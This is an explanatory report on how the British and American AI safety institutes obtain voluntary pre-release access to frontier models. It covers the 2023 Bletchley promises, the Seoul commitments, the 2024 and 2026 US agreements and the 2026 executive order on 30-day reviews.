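# Voluntary pre-deployment access to frontier AI models for government safety institutes

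## What safety institutes do and why they need developers' permission

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test an AI model before its public release. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable models have given this permission to government safety institutes, mainly in Britain and the United States, though no law required it. Safety institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without the powers of a regulator.

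Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts frontier AI, which can serve many purposes, with conventional tools, which perform a specific task. The company that trains and releases a frontier model is its developer; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Because the model has no single purpose, its developer cannot tell from the design what it will be able to do, so somebody has to test it to find out.

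### Between training and release

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. In the time before the public can use the model, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and adds filters and monitoring. The refusals, filters and monitoring are the model's safeguards. The developer also runs its own tests, decides whether and in what form to release the model, and normally publishes a system card, which reports the tests done on the model.

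The main argument for giving a government access before release is that if a tester finds a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can close the gap before any criminal has tried it. If the tester finds it a month after launch, the gap has already been open to every user for a month. And if the developer has published the model's weights, a later fix does not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

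Governments also have their own uses for the test results, whether or not the developer changes anything. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding document, stated that the aim was to keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. An agency that defends hospitals against hackers, for example, can prepare if it learns a few weeks ahead that a much better hacking tool is coming.

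Testing after release is still useful because some abilities appear only when users connect a model to new tools, and because tests on public models provide a baseline for judging the next one. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute described testing models both before and after release, and said that a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals throughout a model's life.

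### What the testers do

According to the same account, the institute picks models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, based partly on how much computing power went into training them. It acknowledges that this approach could miss a risky model. It then examines whether each model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or mount cyber-attacks, how it affects individuals and society (for instance, by manipulating beliefs), whether it can carry out long sequences of actions by itself, and how well its safeguards hold.

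The cheapest method is to ask the model a large set of questions and have another AI model grade its answers against a marking scheme written by experts. In agent tests, the testers give the model tools and a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden marker. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, which tests whether people using the model do better at a task than people using existing tools such as internet search.

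The institute planned to move on to deeper assessments only when the results called for them. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the deepest assessments take several weeks. The institute called this arrangement its ideal end state, so the figures reflect how much time testers wanted and are weak evidence of how much they usually got.

A poor score is harder to interpret than a good one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The institute admitted it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much ability as a determined attacker might. For similar reasons, it declined to treat its tests as certificates. It thought the science was too young for anyone to declare a system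 safe based on them.

### The British and American institutes

The British body began as a small government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its job was to test new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI stands for both names). The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

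UK AISI is a research organisation inside a ministry. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had replaced by November 2026. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It also has priority use of publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The Treasury did not specify a period for that sum, so it does not translate directly into a new annual budget.

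Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute the same week, on 1 November 2023, following President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce.

It has since been renamed twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in under the guise of national security. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name Reuters was using by 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*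 (2026). The Trump administration had by then begun to say "SI" instead of "AI", which Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, attributed to an effort to shift the narrative. The latest renaming barely changed the center's tasks. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" substituted throughout.

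The two bodies differ far more in money and stability. The American centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Garance Burke of the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies. One director of the American centre, hired in April 2026, lost the post within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research.

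### Why they have to ask

An unreleased model exists only as files on computers that its developer controls. Outsiders cannot query it until the developer gives them access, and the developer decides which version they can use and for how long. A legislature could override those decisions, but neither government gave its institute the power to do so.

In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give UK AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that the institute was committed to scientific research and that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A year later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British law. In the United States, CAISI's remit is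 similarly to make voluntary agreements with developers. Stanciuc's summary of an executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 says it asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review.

In October 2026, British ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause gives UK AISI no power until it becomes law. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he did so because Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. The two positions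 are compatible, because ministers could have the power to inspect when they see fit without requiring a test of every frontier model.

Institutes do not need a developer's permission to test models whose weights have been published, usually called open-weight models. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and both institutes have since tested it. Before the weights are published, institutes need the developer's permission, as they do with any other model.

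Open-weight models cannot stand in for closed ones because their capabilities lag behind. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. An institute that could study only published weights would learn about the hacking ability of frontier models some months after the closed models' users did. It could also buy an ordinary account for each closed model at launch, but it could then test the model only with safeguards on and under the same terms as every other customer.

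### What each side gets out of it

The main benefit for governments is early warning, followed closely by expertise. Officials who have tested successive generations of models can say how fast a given ability is growing, which is hard to learn from company announcements. The UK government argued at the outset that ministers needed to understand AI better to make good policy on it. It also had some distrust of developers, and in the press release that launched the institute it spoke of making sure they were not "marking their own homework".

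Developers get specialist testing at public expense. UK AISI's testers may find a weakness that the company's own staff missed, and they report it privately while there is time to fix it. They can also draw on knowledge that developers can't buy. Testers can better judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon if they know which steps real weapon-makers fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. UK AISI considers the ability to use such information an advantage unique to government testers. In the US, the information has to come through other agencies, because CAISI's remit is unclassified evaluations and it must coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence departments on the rest.

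Developers also benefit, because a company's claim that its model is safe is more credible if a government laboratory has checked it. UK AISI attributes this added credibility to the tester's independence, including its freedom to choose which risks to examine. The developer therefore gains most from a tester that looks independent, but the tester cannot start work without the developer's consent.

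The companies' public behaviour suggests that they value the arrangement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and senior figures at Meta and Microsoft all supplied warm statements for the British launch, though none of them promised in those statements to hand over an unreleased model. By August 2026 OpenAI had also urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer that already opens its models to a government laboratory can also argue to legislators that compulsory testing is unnecessary, and at least one company has probably noticed this.

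### What dependence on goodwill means

An institute depends on developers' goodwill in the sense that a developer can refuse, delay or narrow access without legal penalty. Refusal is the easiest to spot. Delay can do nearly as much damage, because an institute that receives a model four days before launch has time for little more than automated questions. A developer can narrow access by, for example, supplying only the version with safeguards on or allowing tests for only some dangers.

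Institutes still depend on developers' permission even when they have written agreements, because most of these are memoranda of understanding, which state an intention to cooperate but normally create no enforceable duty. The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed the first American ones in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. They set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

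A developer that refuses the institute access still loses the free testing, may have to explain itself to journalists and legislators, and risks annoying a government that is also a customer. The strength of these pressures is an empirical question and may vary by company and year.

Even with full access to a model, an institute would also have no authority to hold back its release. The MPs' report lists the lack of a "Power to stop" as a separate gap from the lack of a power to see models. In Burke's comparison with cars, the American road-safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards for manufacturers. The AI institutes do a version of the crash test, but only on models that developers have agreed to let them test, and they have no power to set standards.

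### Main events, June 2023 to December 2026

- June 2023: Rishi Sunak announces that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain early access to their models.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United States announces its AI Safety Institute and Britain launches its own, during the Bletchley Park summit.
- 29 August 2024: The US institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access before and after release.
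- February and June 2025: Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute; the United States renames its own CAISI.
- By July 2026: President Trump signs an executive order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review.
- October 2026: The British government proposes a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems.
- 18 November 2026: A House of Commons committee reports that Britain lacks statutory powers for model access.
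- 6 December 2026: The British business secretary rejects a law requiring independent tests of frontier models.

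## What developers promised Britain in 2023

A testing institute without legal powers can still hold a developer to a promise, if the developer made one. In Britain, the evidence for such a promise is a speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in June 2023 and a group of speeches and documents from the Bletchley Park summit that November. Their wording supports something weaker than a commitment by the leading companies to let the government test new models before release, though ministers, MPs and campaigners have since treated them as one.

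### The London Tech Week speech

On 12 June 2023 Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry event, with a speech on why technology companies should choose Britain. In one sentence of *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said the access would help to build better evaluations and to understand the opportunities and risks of these systems.

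Sunak added no detail, which left a good deal open:

- Sunak did not identify the models. The promise could cover every future release, only the flagship models, or models that the companies were already selling.
- Sunak gave no date or interval and did not mention release at all. "Early" access suggests a model that the public cannot yet use. But a company could give "priority" access to a model already on the market, for instance by lifting the usage limits that apply to ordinary customers.
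- Access could mean anything from a normal account to a copy of the model's weights.
- Nobody undertook to publish the findings, to fix what the testers found or to delay a release because of it.

A week after the speech, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to the TNW article *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

### The Bletchley Park statement

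The promise seemed to become broader and firmer in November. On 2 November, the second day of the summit, Sunak chaired a safety-testing session for AI companies and for governments that Britain considered like-minded (ten countries and the European Union). China took part in other sessions but not this one.

Britain, as chair, published the outcome the same day in *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Together with the governments, these companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They also acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and run safety tests, that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test models too, and that these outside tests should happen before and after deployment. The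 statement does not contain the word "access" or commit any company to give a model to anyone.

The statement is also less favourable to Britain than it looks, because it ties each government's role in outside testing to models "developed within their countries". Most of the listed companies are American, and they could reasonably conclude that their own government should do the testing and then pass the results to London. Governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. The statement also leaves those countries responsible for protecting their own citizens. Neither provision gives the British institute a claim to test an American model itself.

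The wording became firmer as officials and ministers summarised the statement. On the UK government web page that introduces it, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the participants "have agreed to collaborate on testing". In the government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, they "agree a plan". In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. Officials also used "landmark agreement" in the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), but for the Bletchley Declaration, a separate text on the risks of frontier AI that only countries agreed to.

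In the same speech, Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had to their models. This was the closest thing to a promise of access that came out of the summit, but the chair's statement contains nothing equivalent. It is also hard to judge whether the companies deepened Britain's access, because Sunak did not describe the access it already had.

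One participant, Australia's deputy prime minister Richard Marles, said in the press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

### Whether the companies signed anything

The chair's statement carries no signatures, though press reports gave the impression of a signed document. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) said the companies "signed on to the non-binding agreement", and *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, referred to "signatories". Accounts also differ on who was party to the agreement, with Pinsent Masons leaving out xAI, which the chair's statement includes.

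The fullest account of what the companies agreed to comes from Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives in preparing the summit. Six days after it ended, he told MPs that nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, on testing their next generation of models before release (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). When the committee's chair asked whether all the developers at the summit had signed up to give access to their models, Clifford said all nine had.

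Other answers in the same session make this look less solid. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed in the day-two statement to provide access, but the statement contains no such passage. He called the arrangement non-binding and said that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". He also said officials were still negotiating formal access agreements with the three companies from Sunak's June speech, and he mentioned no such negotiations with the other six. He described the agreements as very complex documents because of the commercial, intellectual property and security interests involved. Britain was therefore still working out terms with the three companies when Sunak announced the landmark agreement.

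Clifford gave some details that the speeches had left out. He said that Britain was not asking for model weights, and that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. Testers would use a chat window if the model was a chatbot, be able to retrain it if customers could, and have it in full if the developer planned to publish it. He also said that the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model. This was the most specific public description of the promise in 2023, and it came from the government rather than the developers.

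Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, described the agreement in stronger terms at a later session of the same committee in December (*Oral evidence*, 2023). She said that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" to allow pre-deployment testing, and offered this as proof that their leaders took safety seriously.

The company leaders' statements for the institute's launch contained no promise of access, so they don't settle what developers promised. But Donelan also told MPs that the leading companies had published their safety policies at her request. A developer's own policy is the best starting point for holding it to what it said in 2023, because the rest of the British record consists of other people's descriptions.

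In July 2023 seven of the nine companies had agreed voluntary commitments with the White House that were more definite about which models they covered. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), these included internal and external red-teaming for misuse and national security risks, and sharing information about risks with governments. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the company's most advanced existing model. Companies can hire private contractors for external red-teaming, so these commitments did not promise governments access either.

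### The dispute over what they had promised

The ambiguity did little harm until April 2024, when Politico reported that several developers had not given the British institute their unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments appeared to have "fallen through". It took this as a strong sign that AI companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests.

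Readers of the newsletter asked what the commitments were. One suspected that Politico had imagined them or that the story had been garbled in retelling, but had heard nobody at the companies deny that a commitment existed. A defender of the newsletter argued that, given Sunak's speech and the press release, the companies had very probably made some verbal agreement, and that they had broken its spirit without breaking any specific written commitment. Another participant answered that the informal agreement may have been only the Bletchley session on safety testing, which produced no specific commitments. The defender conceded that, if so, the companies had not violated it, and rewrote the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

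According to the Center for AI Safety, Meta's spokesperson argued that it was an American company and should only have to comply with American regulations. This looks like backing out of the promise as Sunak's speech described it, but it is a defensible reading of the chair's statement, which refers to models developed within each government's own country.

British institutions were inconsistent too. In its May 2024 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that refusing access would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but its press notice for the report referred to developers contravening "the agreement", without "reported". In an update that month, the AI Security Institute referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" as a settled fact and said it had seen real engagement from the leading companies.

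The government could have cleared this up when the committee asked it to name any developer that had refused access and to give the developer's reasons. According to Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, the government replied in January 2025 that the institute was working with multiple developers and that many of the details were commercially sensitive. Later ministerial answers avoided calling access a commitment. The junior minister Narayan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that testing takes place "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. When asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each provided their latest models before release, Narayan (2026) replied, in another answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give a running commentary on testing.

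Clifford's evidence is the best argument that the companies committed themselves. He had helped to organise the summit, he spoke within a week of it, and he was specific about which models and when. The companies' failure to contradict Sunak is weak evidence, because a company negotiating access terms with the British government had good reason not to embarrass the prime minister in public, whatever it thought it had agreed to.

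Every claim that the companies promised access comes from British ministers and officials, who had an interest in presenting the summit as a success. The one text that the companies are on record as joining does not contain the promise. They probably did tell the government that they would cooperate with testing before release, and at least three of them had probably agreed in principle to give access. But the speeches and documents from the summit don't show any of them committing to supply a particular model by a particular date. A critic can fairly accuse a company of disappointing an expectation that it allowed to stand, but not of breaking an agreement, because the published record contains no specific term that a company broke.

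### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

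The Seoul text is worded more cautiously on outside testing than anything Sunak said. Companies assessing risk should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments consider suitable. The home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta is the United States. The companies also undertook to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in their risk assessments. A developer could therefore keep all these commitments without showing Britain an unreleased model, as long as it was open about its process. The Seoul text made it easier to see what each company had agreed to, but it did not turn the Bletchley announcement into an obligation.

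### Six questions to ask of such a promise

In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the British institute, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Before calling a decision like that a broken promise, it is worth checking the promise on six points:

- Speaker: is the developer making the promise, or is somebody else describing it?
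- Signatory: which organisations accepted the text, and is there a public record of their doing so?
- Object: which models does it cover?
- Time: how long before release does access begin?
- Depth: what will the testers be able to see and do?
- Consequence: what happens if the developer refuses, or if the tests go badly?

| Text | Speaker | Signatory | Object | Time | Depth | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
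| Sunak, London Tech Week, June 2023 | Prime minister, describing three companies | None | "Models" | "Early or priority" | Not stated | None |
| UK government, chair's statement, November 2023 | Britain, as chair | None; ten company names listed as participants | Next generation of models | Before and after deployment; no interval | Not stated | None |
| Sunak, summit speech, November 2023 | Prime minister, describing the companies present | None | "New AI models" | Before release; no interval | Deeper than existing access, which he did not describe | None |
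| Clifford to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, November 2023 | Prime minister's representative | Nine companies, by his account; no signed text | Next generation, expected in 2024 | Before release; no interval | The form in which the public would get the model | None; companies could walk away |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The companies | Sixteen companies, on a public list | Each company's own frontier models | Risk assessment before deployment; no date for outside access | Not stated | No release if risks exceed the company's own thresholds; none for refusing outside testers |

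## What the American agreements of 2024 and 2026 provide

Developers signed nothing at Bletchley Park, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with its successor, CAISI, in May 2026. A month later President Trump ordered officials to design a second voluntary arrangement, in which security agencies have the main role. The president's order seems to be the only one of these documents that the public can read in full, so accounts of the others have to rely on press releases, officials' remarks and leaks.

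### The memoranda of August 2024

The US institute announced both memoranda on 29 August 2024. NIST said they covered access to "major new models" before and after release, and joint research on how to evaluate models' capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

Anthropic had already let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with the American institute under an agreement between the two bodies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop also judged that the memoranda went further than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had given the Biden administration, because the memoranda let government staff examine the models.

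Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda themselves. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service criticized the agreements for not providing for public transparency about testing and for leaving out some frontier developers.

The memoranda almost certainly do not oblige either company to hand over a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding and without penalties, which is normal for a memorandum of understanding. Some clauses may still be binding. Parties often make the confidentiality clause enforceable and leave the rest as a statement of intent, and it would be surprising if two companies sharing trade secrets had not asked for that. This is a guess, however, and outsiders cannot check it without the texts.

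NIST's announcement also leaves out most of what a tester would need to plan work. It does not specify how long before release access begins, so it could be two months or two days. It does not define "major", so a developer can presumably decide that an upgrade is too small to count. Nor does it cover what the institute may publish, whether the company can edit a report first, or which other agencies may see the results. It gives no end date for the memoranda and no procedure for leaving them. It is safest for an official negotiating a similar deal to assume that either side could leave at any time.

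The companies' statements add a little detail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models", in a post quoted by SC Magazine. Taken literally, that covers every future model, a broader scope than NIST's "major new models". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told reporters that the institute would test his company's models "before widespread deployment". A model used by only a few hundred selected customers has arguably not reached widespread deployment, so Clark's phrase could allow the institute's access to begin after those customers already have the model.

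Altman added that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". Jackson took the remark as a dig at SB-1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that the state assembly had passed the day before. OpenAI had written to California lawmakers with concerns about the bill, which, unlike the memorandum, carried penalties.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for government evaluations before and after release and for research on frontier capabilities and AI security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

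The 2026 announcement describes working methods in more detail than the 2024 one. Evaluators from across the government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The agreements allow tests in classified environments. Developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

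It is hard to tell which of these are terms of the agreements. NIST says the agreements provide for classified testing, but it describes reduced safeguards only as something developers tend to provide. A company that offered CAISI only the public version of a model might therefore be departing from common practice without violating its agreement. NIST also wrote that the drafters had left flexibility to respond to advances in AI. Flexible wording helps when a new kind of model appears, but it also makes it harder to show that a company hasn't met its obligations.

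The two older memoranda, with Anthropic and OpenAI, changed as well. NIST says the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A government spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", although Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) had applied the word "renegotiated" to the three new agreements. By May 2026, therefore, five developers had agreements on the Trump administration's terms.

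Nobody has said when OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the new terms or what changed in them. Work with both companies continued in the meantime. In 2025, CAISI helped them find security flaws in their systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

The two announcements suggest a change of emphasis. The stated subject was AI safety in 2024, with the Biden administration's executive order as background, and national security in 2026, when the aims included a clear view within government of "the state of international AI competition". The 2024 announcement also promised close work with UK AISI, which the 2026 announcement does not mention. This omission is weak evidence that cooperation with Britain had lapsed, because the 2026 press release was about three American companies, but it left British officials without a public American statement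 that the new agreements provided for cooperation.

The Commerce Department removed its page about the May agreements within a week. Visitors first got an error message and were later redirected to CAISI's website, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. The removal may have reflected a change of policy or been routine website maintenance. It withheld little information because NIST published its own announcement, but anyone who relies on such a page has reason to keep a copy.

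### What Executive Order 14409 says

While CAISI was completing these agreements, the White House was drafting a second scheme. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Much of the order concerns defending government computer systems. Section 3, on access to new models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a benchmarking process and a voluntary framework.

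The benchmarking process is classified and measures how good a model is at cyber operations. Officials must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser, the national cyber director and others.

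The voluntary framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

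The 30 days in the second item come before the developer gives the model to its selected partners, which can be earlier than the public release. News reports often omit this and describe the item as 30 days of access before release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's 30 days would run from 2 August to 1 September, and the public would wait another month. The order doesn't fix the gap between the partners' access and the public's, so the developer could also give the partners only a day's head start.

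The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model on a Friday and released it to partners the following Monday would have complied with the wording of the order. A useful clause would set a minimum instead, because testing bodies usually have too little time.

The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside it. The public description of CAISI's agreements has no such limit and refers to national security risks in general.

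CAISI has no defined part in the new scheme. Lutnick had made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, but the order never names it. The order mentions NIST, CAISI's parent body, only as one that the lead agencies consult, through the commerce secretary, when they design the scheme. NIST is not among the officials whom the NSA director must consult about which models to cover.

Under its final provision, nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The order doesn't list tests for the government to run during the 30 days. It also doesn't specify what officials should do if the results alarm them, so they could ask the developer to wait, but the developer could refuse.

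This clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or the government from using its powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service pointed to one example of a tougher approach, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to take part in a voluntary review would surely consider that case.

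The order gives developers no legal protection either. Under a standard clause at the end, it creates no right enforceable against the United States. A company whose secrets leaked during a review therefore could not sue under the order and would need to rely on a separate agreement or an existing law.

In its July analysis, the Congressional Research Service identified several ways the scheme could fall short. Major developers might decline to join, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too brief to find the risks. Government computers holding details of unreleased models would become a target for spies and criminals. Participating companies might face probing questions about model design, training data and the results of their own tests. The order also provided no new money, so it was unclear who would pay for the technical work.

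### How 90 days became 30

In late April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block their release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order Trump later signed follows that design.

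The length of the government's access was harder to settle. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, raised concerns. Technology leaders had already assembled at the White House, according to *New AI Executive Order* by the law firm Jenner & Block. On 2 June Trump privately signed a revised version with a 30-day access period.

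The other notable change BGR found was that the signed order has the lead agencies go through the secretary of commerce instead of consulting the director of NIST directly, as in the May draft. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice-President Vance, called the revision "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts. The government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose who saw them early, and companies would still fear that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

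Cooksey's reading comes from a lobbying firm and may be biased towards its clients, but it fits the signed text. The cut from 90 days to 30 was a concession to industry, though some companies had wanted 14. The cut doesn't show clearly how much the government lost, because both figures were maximums and a developer could refuse access altogether.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House met its deadline for the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

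The next day officials went through the document with invited companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies in the process. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so the companies had to rely largely on memory of the rules when making decisions about their unreleased products.

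People who attended or heard about the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. The fullest account is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 4 August:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those conditions.
- Open models are outside the scheme, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
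- During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and keeps detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Early versions would give the government more warning, but a late version has most of its training and safeguards in place, so it is closer to what users will get. However, companies can make fewer changes to a nearly finished model and have more reason to resent a delay.

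The leaked definition does not match the order very well. The order covers a model if it passes a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, while the framework, as sources described it, has a looser test that includes national security risks of every kind. Perhaps companies are meant to use the looser test to decide when to get in touch, and the classified threshold then determines whether the model is covered. One source gave Axios a less charitable explanation in September, saying that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model.

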